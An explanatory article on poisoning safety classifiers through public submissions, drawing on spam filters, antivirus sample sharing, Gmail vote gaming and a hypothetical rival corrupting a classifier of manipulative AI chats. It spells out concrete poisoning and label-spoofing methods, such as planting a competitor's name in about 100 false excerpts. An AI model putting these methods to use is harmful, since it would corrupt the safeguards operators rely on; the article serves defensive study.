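# Poisoning risks when safety classifiers learn from open public submissions

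## How a safety classifier learns from public submissions

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, such as an email, a web page, a file or a conversation with an AI system, is harmful. Mail services use classifiers to divert spam, browser makers use them to warn people about fraudulent sites, and AI companies run them alongside their chatbots. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), for instance, describes smaller AI systems that detect requests to the company's model Claude Fable 5 in restricted areas of biology. When one of them detects such a request, a less capable model answers instead.

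A safety classifier learns from a training set of examples, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. Operators gather many examples themselves. Some also accept submissions, which are examples that members of the public send in, usually with a claim about what they show. Submitters can send false examples as well as true ones. Poisoning means corrupting a classifier by placing chosen examples or labels in its training data, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls.

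### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an action. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), gives each message a score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as good mail, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

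The score comes from counting words. For each word, SpamBayes compares the share of spam messages in the training set that contain it with the share of good messages that contain it:

word score = spam share / (spam share + good share)

A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1. The program then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few messages are weak evidence, and combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the message. Classifiers built on language models don't keep a table of word scores and can take context into account, but they can also learn to treat as suspicious anything that regularly appears in training examples labelled "harmful".

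A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Lowering the classifier's threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. Which error is worse depends on the potential harm. *The War Against Spam*, by the Gmail engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, calls unsolicited advertisements merely annoying but the consequences of a successful phishing message severe, and so considers weighting errors on phishing more heavily. Anthropic reasoned the same way about biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It later retrained the classifier on new data, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests.

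That sort of caution can drive users away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Nelson and colleagues point out that enough false positives will lead a user to turn off a spam filter, which lets in all the spam.

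Operators therefore tend to choose a tolerable rate of false alarms first, then set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, while an earlier one had refused 0.38%.

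### Why operators accept examples from strangers

The webmail spam button is the most familiar public intake. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* says that Google receives a copy of each message a user reports and may analyse it, and a help page for administrators says these reports train Gmail to identify similar messages in future. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that uses the reports to count spam and good mail from each sender's address and domain, which gives the sender a reputation score. The system also learns classification rules from the reported mail. People report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything, so if fewer than half the recipients of a new spam campaign click the button, a careless operator could train the classifier on most of the campaign's messages labelled as good mail.

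Google's phishing classifier received about a thousand web addresses a day in reports from users and five million from spam emails, according to *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010). It scored each page and added those with high scores to the blacklist that several browsers used.

The public also reports manipulation, on a much smaller scale. The Dark Patterns Tip Line, now run from Stanford, collects examples of websites and apps whose design tricks or pressures people. Its form, *Report a Dark Pattern*, requires the company or product, recommends screenshots and leaves the email address optional. According to its *About* page, the Tip Line received hundreds of submissions in its first phase, which began in May 2021. Staff review submissions before publication and use them for research and policy work; the project describes no automatic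 classifier.

AI companies also take reports of requests that their classifiers wrongly blocked. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic invites users to submit such reports and says they help it narrow the safeguards.

In return, operators see new kinds of harm early. Taylor and colleagues saw the source and content of a dedicated phishing campaign change by the hour, and Whittaker and colleagues found that most phishing pages lasted less than a day. A public address for suspicious emails run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received 55.7 million reports by June 2026, according to Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026). Those reports led to the removal of 250,000 scams, or roughly one for every 220 reports. In the service's first months, in 2020, 10% of the scams came down within an hour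 of a report and 40% within a day, according to Police Professional's *One million scam reports in just two months*.

Checking submissions sacrifices some of that speed. PhishTank, a public phishing list whose members verify one another's reports by hand, took a median of more than ten hours to verify each page in March 2009 and more than fifty in June. But the checks showed that only 47,203 of the 139,340 suspected pages PhishTank evaluated in the first half of that year were phishing. Whittaker and colleagues expected that without verification the list would fill with false positives from "innocent confusion or malicious abuse".

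Operators have less reason to rush when the submissions are chat excerpts. A phishing page may be gone by evening, but a manipulative habit in an AI assistant will probably persist at least until the next model update, so an operator can spend days checking the excerpts. The public mainly contributes variety to these collections, because users encounter situations that an in-house team would not think of.

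### One submission, six stages

Suppose a public form collects chat excerpts from people who say an AI assistant manipulated them. The operator trains a classifier on 5,000 excerpts labelled "manipulative" and 5,000 labelled "harmless". A rival company wants the classifier to treat a competing product's name as a sign of manipulation, so that it flags ordinary conversations that mention the product. Each excerpt the company submits goes through intake, screening, labelling, multiplication into variants, training and release.

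The sender controls nearly everything at intake: the text, the product it names, the accompanying claim, the time of sending and the number of copies. Anyone can type up a fake chat and paste it in. One sender may also pose as many people by using Sybil accounts, which look independent but belong to one party. Taylor and colleagues found spammers creating thousands of these accounts, with hired or unwitting humans solving the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. Provenance, the record of where an example came from and what the operator did to it, also begins at intake. Without that record, an operator who discovers one false excerpt will struggle to find the rest of the batch.

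Screening removes unsuitable submissions, such as duplicates, nonsense and off-topic material. The operator sets the rules, but an outsider can send trial submissions to learn which ones get through, at least when the outcome is visible. Google's phishing system dropped any address on a hand-made list of 2,778 busy, reputable sites before scoring it. This protected a large bank's home page from false reports, but not a small firm missing from the list. For the hypothetical form, a quality check may even favour the rival, whose invented excerpts can be tidier and more complete than what an upset user pastes in.

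Next a labeller, which may be a person, an account or a model, assigns the verdict (much of the literature says "annotator"). If the operator simply adopts the submitter's claim, the outsider also chooses the label. Careful labelling by staff prevents this, and operators can check the staff with gold questions, which are items whose correct label the operators already know. But an attack can work even when every label is correct. In the attacks that Nelson and colleagues built, every attack email really was spam and was labelled as spam, and the damage came from the extra words inside it. The rival can do the same by writing plainly manipulative dialogues that each name the competing product. An honest labeller will correctly mark them all "manipulative".

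Labels can also come from a machine. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public game in which players try to trick a language model and the system labels their attacks. Google labelled its phishing training data from its own published blacklist, so one wrong entry could teach the classifier to produce more. To break such loops, staff manually reviewed the pages users submitted and the errors they reported, which made up less than 1% of everything that came in.

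Many operators then multiply their examples. A language model can rewrite one excerpt as twenty, in different wording or other languages, and Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data generated from written rules about what is harmful. Outsiders have no access to this stage, but it multiplies any examples they planted earlier. A hundred false excerpts added to the 10,000 make a poisoning rate of about 1%. If the operator turns each of those hundred into twenty variants and leaves the older examples alone, the rate rises to almost 17%, but if the operator multiplies everything equally, it stays near 1%.

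During training, an outsider can still influence only the timing of submissions. Google retrained its phishing classifier daily on about ten million samples from the previous three months, so a false example could take effect within a day and would drop out after about three months. The classifier may learn a general bias or a backdoor, which is a planted rule that makes it err only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. To guard against both, operators can keep a trusted set of examples that they gathered and checked themselves, with no contributions from outsiders.

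Once the new version is released, the attacker can send it test inputs, see whether the attack worked, and adjust the next batch of submissions. Taylor and colleagues mention that sorting a user's spam folder by score would encourage people to find false positives, but would also help spammers who regularly test whether their messages arrive. Complaints about wrong blocks, true or invented, may also be used in the next round of training.

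### Three questions about any attack

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems in three ways. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data ("causative") or only probes a finished classifier for weaknesses ("exploratory"). The second is whether the attack produces false negatives, which violate "integrity", or false positives, which violate "availability" because they block legitimate content. The third is whether the attack concerns one particular input ("targeted") or a broad class of inputs ("indiscriminate"). These distinctions are independent and so give eight classes of attack, although the paper treats each distinction, especially the last, as a matter of degree.

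An attack through a public form is causative, and four classes remain:

| | One target | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | A rival makes one product's name count as manipulation | Someone floods the form until the classifier flags ordinary chats and the operator turns it off |
| **Misses** | A vendor gets its own assistant's pressure tactics into the "harmless" class | Someone blurs the two classes until most manipulation gets through |

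Both rows include real cases. Whoever fed doctored files to Microsoft's antivirus automation wanted false alarms, and the spammers who cast fraudulent "not spam" votes wanted misses. Early theoretical work also considered commercial motives. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants traffic to a competitor's web store blocked. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends a customer spam full of the names of competing companies, their products and their employees, so that the filter will hide the competitors' bids.

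*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al., 2025), a newer scheme from the US standards agency NIST, adds privacy to the things an attacker may violate. According to the OECD's summary, it also sorts attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge of the learning process. The rival in this example needs little such knowledge because they already have the one word that matters.

The SpamBayes formula illustrates why targeting one name takes few submissions. Suppose the product's name occurs in 40 of the 5,000 manipulative excerpts and 40 of the 5,000 harmless ones, which gives it a word score of 0.5. If the rival adds 100 manipulative excerpts that contain the name, it occurs in 140 of 5,100 manipulative excerpts and still in 40 of 5,000 harmless ones, and its score rises to 0.77. A common word that occurs in 4,500 excerpts of each class, and in all 100 of the rival's, stays at 0.50. The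 rest of a conversation can outweigh the name's score, but if the name does change the verdict, the operator may not notice. Conversations that mention the product form a slice, a subset of inputs that share one feature. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged all 40 harmless excerpts in that slice, its accuracy over the original 10,000 would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

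## Competitors and shared samples in the antivirus industry

The closest real precedent for a rival who poisons public submissions comes from the antivirus industry. Antivirus firms compete for the same customers but build their products partly from a shared pool of files. Much of the sharing runs through VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a suspicious file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists inspect what users upload, and the firms behind them use the results to improve their own systems. Under a sharing policy that ESET, a Slovak antivirus firm, quotes on its support forum, a firm normally receives the files that its own scanner passed and at least one other scanner flagged. If one firm wrongly flags a harmless file, all the others can therefore receive it as a threat they missed.

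Antivirus firms automate most of their sample processing because malware is plentiful and each variety is short-lived. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe the pipeline at Microsoft, where both worked. Software inspects each incoming file, records what it does when run, and collects other firms' verdicts on it. An automatic classifier then uses these results and the file's reputation to judge whether it is malicious. If it classifies the file as malicious, another program writes a signature, a pattern the antivirus product uses to recognise the file, and Microsoft sends it to customers. Reports from customers' machines, known as telemetry, should then reveal any false positives.

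A single file can be enough to produce an antivirus signature, whereas a trained statistical classifier usually needs several examples before its scores move much. An operator can also undo a bad signature by deleting it, but has to retrain a poisoned classifier. The antivirus cases are therefore better evidence of how false examples get in and spread than of how many it takes to corrupt a classifier.

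### Copied verdicts

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then ran a larger version of the experiment for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. Staff created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times, according to the company's account on Securelist, *On the way to better testing*. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

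Copying probably doesn't explain all of those detections. Kaspersky conceded that some came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules about what suspicious code looks like. It also gave no count for the ten files without a false detection, a comparison that would have shown how much copying contributed. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), ESET's researchers objected that several firms had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one firm had merely marked them "suspicious" in its online scanner. They also noted a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. If those products had begun treating signs of that compiler as evidence of malware, the experiment had caused false positives on software that nobody had submitted.

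Another Russian firm, Dr.Web, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Nobody had planted a false verdict this time, so the first errors came from the scanners' own rules, and only the later ones could have been copied.

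Firms copied each other's detections partly because product tests rewarded it. A tester with hundreds of thousands of files can't check them all, so some testers treated a file as malicious if several scanners flagged it. When those scanners wrongly flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly passed it lost marks for missing malware. Kaspersky blamed these cheap tests for the copying and admitted that it sometimes followed other scanners too.

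The trouble with a copied verdict is that it looks like a second opinion. Suppose that each scanner wrongly flags one harmless file in 100. If three scanners judge independently, all three will wrongly flag the same file about once in a million. If two of them simply copy the first, it will happen once in 100, and an observer will still see three detections. A standard statistical formula covers the cases in between. If the errors of *n* labellers have an average correlation of *r*, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of

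*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent labellers. Fifteen scanners with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. An attacker who knows which firm the others follow needs to fool only that one, and when the others fall into line, the first firm may take their agreement as confirmation.

Some readers of KrebsOnSecurity defended the practice in the comments. One said that more than 100,000 new files appeared each day, too many for any single company to analyse, so relying on one another's findings was a sensible division of labour. That is a good reason to use other firms' verdicts to choose which files to examine first. ESET's *Man Myth Malware Multi Scanning* (2011) describes labs that may look more closely at a file, possibly by hand, if more than one scanner flags it. The danger is that a lab will use another firm's verdict as the label without examining the file itself.

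An operator who collects chat excerpts can make the same mistake. Three language models that vote on an excerpt may have learned from the same data, and if another company has already flagged an excerpt, one sender may have submitted it to both companies. As a check, the operator can use gold questions, giving all the labellers the same harmless excerpts and counting how often they err on the same ones.

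In 2016 VirusTotal began requiring every scanning company that received the others' verdicts to contribute its own scanner to the public site (VirusTotal, 2016). The security writer Graham Cluley told SecurityWeek that some vendors had until then effectively used VirusTotal as their detection engine while contributing nothing. The rule addressed this free riding, but contributing firms could still copy one another.

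### The attack of March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems issued three wrong detections that affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours and found that someone had fed the systems hundreds of doctored files the day before, according to Jia and Batchelder (2013). Batchelder later told Reuters that many customers had called because the antivirus program had quarantined printer software, and that it had taken him about six hours to work out why (iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*).

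The attacker had started with genuine, harmless programs. They inserted fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other firms used to detect malware into each program's resource section, the part of a Windows program that holds things like icons and text. They then uploaded the doctored files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Microsoft's automated system misclassified the doctored files as disguised malware and generated "proactive" signatures, which are meant to catch related files as well. But it based the signatures on the clean code that the doctored files shared with the originals, so the signatures matched the genuine programs on customers' computers.

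Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. WeLiveSecurity put a virus lab's intake at tens of thousands of samples a day in 2010, so the whole campaign was perhaps one per cent of a single day's files. Microsoft released the three detections even though it already tested its signatures before release, kept large lists of clean files and monitored live results. Its own analysis misread the planted fragments, which suggests that Sharov was wrong to tell KrebsOnSecurity that a firm which analyses every file itself will never be fooled like this.

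A second wave, of about 2,000 junk files, began on 29 April and was still going when Batchelder and Jia presented their findings in October. The files were apparently designed to find weak signatures. Some of Microsoft's signatures identified a file by a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, and used a type of checksum for which it is easy to construct two different files with the same number. One junk file matched the signature of a known trojan, and another matched that of VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old video games. The wave came close to causing a false positive, but Microsoft reported none.

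Many firms passed the junk files on and wrote detections for them. Two crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing company. Its head, Andreas Marx, explained that vendors gave files to aggregators such as VirusTotal, which shared them with testers and other vendors. Testers selected their samples but ultimately trusted the vendors who supplied them. Once the files were in the test set, vendors had a reason to detect them whether or not they were harmful.

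Batchelder and Jia expected a more dangerous version to follow. An attacker would alter real malware until its signature also matched a chosen harmless program, then get the target firm to detect the malware. The malware label would be correct, so even a careful analyst who examined the file would approve it. They searched three months of records for evidence that someone had already used Microsoft's products this way and found six suspicious events, none conclusive.

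Kaspersky (2015) recounts a similar case in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. In November 2012, his company's products wrongly flagged the Steam gaming client, the QQ messenger and Mail.ru's game centre. Over several months beforehand, the company had received several dozen slightly altered copies of those programs with malicious code added, and had correctly stored them as malware. The false positives began only when the real developers released updates, which the system matched to the altered copies because they were so similar. An operator who tests a new classifier only against current harmless content could miss this kind of attack.

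AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples roughly four times a year for about four years. Avast found doctored network drivers that had been duplicated for different language versions.

### An attacker nobody identified

In August 2015 Reuters reported an allegation that Kaspersky Lab had been behind such attacks. The story, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), relied on two anonymous former employees. They said the company had secretly tricked competitors' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They also said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals who he felt were imitating his software. In their account, researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' products, added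 malicious code to common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. They said the campaign had lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives at competitors. It called the accusations "meritless and simply false", described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment whose files it had given to the media, and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. Two weeks later, Reuters asked the company about emails the news agency had obtained from anonymous sources. Kaspersky questioned whether the emails were genuine and repeated its denial.

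The two sources said they belonged to the small group that knew of the operation, but they declined to describe any particular attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on the printer software. The method the sources described resembles what Microsoft saw, but this is weak support for their account because Microsoft had made the method public in 2013. Kaspersky's losses in 2012 are also inconclusive, since the account of them comes from Kaspersky itself. Sharov, who ran Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, doubted the allegation and questioned its timing, as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening.

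Another theory came from Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, who suspected well-equipped malware writers of attacking the industry for fun. At a private meeting of security firms in 2013, participants considered another antivirus company, or a powerful attacker adjusting its malware to avoid detection. Nobody has established who carried out the attack of March 2013. Batchelder told his staff not to try, because the industry's systems all relied on trust and needed fixing whoever was responsible. That makes sense for an engineer, but it also means the attacker faced no visible consequences. An operator who accepts anonymous submissions shouldn't count on exposure to deter a rival.

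### What Microsoft changed

Batchelder and Jia listed the following changes to Microsoft's pipeline. The last column gives the gap that each change appears to leave.

| Weakness | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The automation based signatures on the clean code in doctored files | Detect doctored clean files automatically, and give them only "static" signatures, aimed at a specific file | Doctored files that the detector fails to recognise |
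| Attackers could build a file to match a static signature's checksum | Also require a match on SHA-1, a much longer fingerprint that is far harder to forge | Signatures of other types |
| False telemetry could give a file an undeserved reputation | Monitor telemetry for anomalies | False reports that arrive slowly and look ordinary |
| Files gained importance as firms passed them around, even if no user had ever encountered them | Require firms that share a sample to attest where they got it | False or careless attestations |
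| Firms earned "credit" for detecting a file | Stop giving that credit in the automation's rules | Errors that several firms make independently |

Batchelder and Jia give the last rule only a few words, but it probably means that one firm's detection of a file no longer counts by itself as evidence that the file is malware. This stops an attacker from turning one planted detection into apparent agreement among many firms. Attestation requires a firm to state where it found a sample. None of the crafted files had ever appeared on a real user's computer, so a firm bound by this rule couldn't honestly present one as a threat in circulation. For chat excerpts, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that the conversation took place, such as a record from the service that hosted it.

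Microsoft also examined the telemetry it received through Tor. About one machine in 100,000 used Tor, and these machines seemed to be infected four times as often as others but sent only a tenth as much junk. Microsoft would therefore have lost some useful reports if it had refused all anonymous senders.

The industry also tried to help firms recognise harmless software. Virus Bulletin (2013) reported on a shared database, developed through the engineering association IEEE, where developers could submit details of their legitimate programs for all antivirus firms to use. VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* describes a later service that lets developers whose identity VirusTotal has verified upload their own clean files, and notifies antivirus firms when they flag one. Both protect only developers who take part, much as Google's list of reputable sites left out small firms.

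In 2015 security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because firms were less ready to accept a competitor's verdict. It is hard to tell how much the defences contributed. AVG stopped receiving bad samples in early 2013, after it added filters and improved its detection, but whoever was sending them may have given up.

### Learned strings and spoofed labels

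Later experiments suggest that scanners remained easy to mislead. In *MalFusion*, Shaila G and Faloutsos (2024) inserted the letters "PD" between the characters of every piece of text in the source code of malware for devices such as routers. The number of VirusTotal scanners that detected the programs fell from about 25 to between two and three. Two weeks after the upload, it had risen to about 20.

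The researchers then put the altered text into a harmless 41-line program that sorts numbers. No scanner had flagged the original program, but about seven flagged the new versions. Fortinet flagged the program when it contained a garbled version of the text "(null)", but not when it contained the ordinary version, very probably because it had got the garbled text from the researchers' own uploads. The scanners that caught the most malware also tended to make these mistakes.

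When the researchers resubmitted the same harmless files a year later, the number of scanners flagging them had risen to between 22 and 23, well above the eight that the researchers treated as a sign of malware. They concluded that the scanners had no process for correcting such errors. Copying could also explain the rise, because VirusTotal's sharing policy would have sent the files to the firms whose scanners had not flagged them at first. The study can't separate the two explanations, and it used a single harmless program, so the exact numbers may not apply to other software.

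These wrong verdicts can spread into machine learning, because researchers and security companies often use VirusTotal's results to label their training data. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) call this attack label spoofing in *Trust Under Siege*. They hid a tiny known malicious file in each of a set of harmless Android apps, in one case an image of 55 bytes. The file did nothing when the app ran. They uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, and scanners flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without a malicious file, and no scanner flagged any of them.

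The attack exploits a difference between the data used for labelling and the data used for training. The scanners read the whole app, including the folder with the hidden file, but the three systems that Lan and colleagues used to turn apps into training data ignore that folder. The classifier therefore receives what looks like a harmless app, labelled as malware. A chat classifier could have the same flaw. If labellers read a whole conversation but the classifier trains only on its last thousand words, a manipulative opening would cause an innocent ending to be labelled "manipulative".

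To avoid contaminating public data, Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning itself on about 41,000 apps, using four fifths of them for training. They measured how much malware each classifier caught when set to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless apps. When 1% of the training apps (328) were poisoned, a neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%, although results varied by about as much between runs. The rate for a classifier built from decision trees fell from 85% to 84%. When 20% were poisoned, the neural network caught 8% of malware and the decision trees caught 72%.

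Attacking a single app took far fewer examples. Lan and colleagues added slightly different copies of TikTok's data to the training set, all labelled as malware. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make three different classifiers flag the real TikTok app when their thresholds allowed 1% false positives. At that threshold, overall detection changed by only about one percentage point, so a test of general accuracy would probably have missed the attack. At the stricter 0.1% threshold, 10 to 50 copies succeeded up to half the time against the decision trees, and less often against the other two classifiers. The researchers made the copies by editing the apps' numerical descriptions directly, so they did not show that five real uploads would pass through a company's full pipeline and have the same effect.

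## Vote gaming and false reports in email and social media

The antivirus attackers needed some skill to build files that would mislead automated analysis. On a webmail service or a social network, an attacker only has to click "not spam" or "report" many times from many accounts. Such campaigns are common, and most are simpler than poisoning, though people often use that word for all of them.

A false vote can change a figure that a fixed rule or a moderator acts on, such as the number of complaints against a post or the average rating of an app. It can also become a label in a classifier's training set. Changing the figure harms only the item or sender that the attackers voted on, and the operator can repair the damage by deleting the false votes and recalculating. A classifier poisoned by false labels also misclassifies content that nobody has voted on, and the operator has to retrain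 it.

In Gmail, a single user report can affect both the sender's reputation and the spam filter's learned rules. Taylor and colleagues regard the reputation score as a simple form of learning. Gmail immediately labels messages from senders with very low reputations as spam, so false votes on a sender's messages can affect how it treats later messages from that sender.

### Fraudulent "not spam" votes

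The largest documented case comes from a webmail provider. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of its users' votes on whether messages were spam. Spammers were already using bots, programs that act on remote command, to send spam from many compromised accounts, and had begun to use the accounts to vote as well. When spam arrived in a compromised account, the bot voted "not spam". The provider's system then recorded the message as legitimate, so the IP address that sent it could keep sending spam for longer. The researchers called this a vote gaming attack.

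Existing detection methods failed to catch the voters, probably in part because they looked for accounts that sent spam. An account that only receives mail and votes on it sends no suspicious messages. Each vote also looks normal by itself, since honest users sometimes move messages out of their junk folders.

Bots are easier to recognise as a group. Ramachandran (2011) points out in *Mitigating spam using network-level features* that a bot can't act independently of the others in its network. Clustering exploits this by sorting accounts into groups that behave alike. Suppose 5,000 accounts each rescue three messages from the spam folder in a month. No single account stands out, but the group is easy to see if all 5,000 rescue mail from the same few senders and hardly anyone else does.

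Ramachandran and colleagues built a clustering method that could handle the provider's volume of votes. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find accounts that sent spam. If the false positive rate means the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them. An operator can still use a detector like this to decide whose votes to count, because ignoring those users' votes would affect them very little, while closing their accounts would do serious harm.

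This is strong evidence of false labels on a huge scale because it comes from real votes. The researchers describe how these votes distorted sender reputation, which let spammers keep using their addresses. Any filter trained on the same votes would also have learned from corrupted data, but the votes alone don't show how much that changed its verdicts.

Microsoft had described a version with hired voters the year before. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010), who managed safety services at Microsoft, announced the company's lawsuit against Boris Mizhen and others. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts on Hotmail, its webmail service, and paid people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. It also alleged that they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft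 Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. Spread over two million accounts, that is an average of one vote per account every ten days, so a limit on votes per account would have had to be extremely strict to stop it.

An associate of Mizhen then allegedly contacted Microsoft and persuaded a person there to unblock the messages, citing the statistics from the false votes as proof that recipients wanted them. Operators of public forms should expect the same approach, since a vendor who appeals against a block and cites favourable user feedback may have written that feedback.

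All of this comes from Microsoft's side of a lawsuit, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost. Still, Microsoft had little reason to invent the embarrassing detail that its own staff had been fooled. Mizhen had also settled an earlier Microsoft suit over Hotmail spam for $2 million. Virus Bulletin (2010) took the case as a warning to developers whose filters learn from users' votes. The warning was sensible, but the public accounts show only that the votes distorted Microsoft's statistics, not that its filter learned to misclassify email.

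### What Gmail's engineers saw

By 2012, Gmail's abuse address was receiving more than 40 reports a second, or about 3.5 million a day. In *Abuse at scale*, a talk about his work at Google, Hearn (2012) said that software reviewed almost all of them. He described reporting mechanisms as "frequently gamed" and said individual reports were so uneven that they were useful only in aggregate.

Google grouped the reports into feeds, and Hearn found it hard to decide which feeds to trust. He warned in his slides that "trusted partners" have an incentive to become untrusted ones. The slides don't give a reason, but the likely reason is that spammers would pay a partner whose reports could automatically get a sender blocked or cleared. Hearn preferred feeds that combined reports from many users and had an active anti-abuse team, because spammers would game any feed that nobody was defending.

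Aggregation can't protect a small public form in this way. A few hundred false reports have little effect among millions a day, but a determined sender could write a large share of the submissions to a form that receives only hundreds, as the Dark Patterns Tip Line did at first.

Hearn also reported that sellers charged $120 to $150 for a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts, which he said made bulk spam uneconomic. At those prices, someone who wants to send 100 false chat excerpts from 100 accounts would pay only $12 to $15 for the accounts, so phone verification can stop a spammer without deterring a rival company.

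Attackers also obtained accounts by hijacking them. From April 2010, Google saw attackers try more than a million stolen logins and get into more than 100,000 accounts a day. Two years later, according to Hearn, automated login checks had largely ended hijacking through Gmail's website. But a hijacked account has a real owner and often years of ordinary activity, so an attacker may temporarily control even an old account with a good record.

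*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) contains the clearest statement that spammers were trying to corrupt Gmail's training data. Bursztein wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He called the technique model skewing because the attackers want to move the boundary the classifier has learned between good and bad mail.

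Bursztein was describing his own employer's system, so his report is good evidence that the attempts took place. He did not say how many accounts were involved or whether the attempts changed the filter's behavior. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so attackers could conceivably have skewed one component without getting much more spam delivered.

Bursztein also described "feedback weaponization", in which people use false feedback to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He counts this as data poisoning too, but an average rating can fall without any classifier being trained on the ratings. He also reproduced a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, a motive similar to the rival's in the chat-excerpt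 example. The post shows that somebody was discussing the idea, but not that a company carried it out.

The party that seems to benefit from an attack may not be responsible for it. Bursztein had seen many cases of attackers giving fake support to legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to provoke Google into punishing the content's owner. If a form receives a clumsy flood of submissions favouring one AI company, that company's competitors may have sent them.

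### The campaign against Google's toxicity classifier

In September 2016, 4chan users set out to make Google's software censor the company's own name. Their target was Conversation AI, a project by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw to detect abusive comments automatically. According to Mic's *4chan's new racist code*, a list of code words posted on the board on 21 September replaced slurs with the names of well-known brands and products, using "Google" to mean black people. In *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, Kantrowitz found archived posts in which some participants of "Operation Google" cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example of how racists could manipulate an AI system.

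Like the SpamBayes attacks of Nelson and colleagues, the plan did not need false labels, because any racist comment that used "Google" as a slur really was toxic.

In *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, Couts predicted that the campaign would fail because Conversation AI could distinguish racist uses of the word from ordinary ones. Some participants worried about this too, according to the New Statesman. But the magazine also reported a journalist's test in which the phrase "I shit you not" scored 98 out of 100 for personal attack. A classifier that makes this mistake gives single words too much weight relative to context.

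The popularity of the name the 4chan users chose was probably a better defence, because common words are harder to taint. Under the SpamBayes formula, a word that occurs in 1% of harmless comments must occur in 4% of toxic ones to reach a score of 0.8. In a training set with 100,000 toxic comments, that means 4,000 comments. For a small company whose name occurs in only 0.01% of harmless comments, 40 toxic comments would be enough.

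Some of them gave up on the classifier and tried to damage the brand directly by turning "Google" into a slur that people would use. Others used the code in earnest in racist posts on Twitter. The news reports make the original intention clear, but they contain no evidence that any of these posts reached Jigsaw's training data or changed its classifier, so Operation Google was at most an attempt at poisoning.

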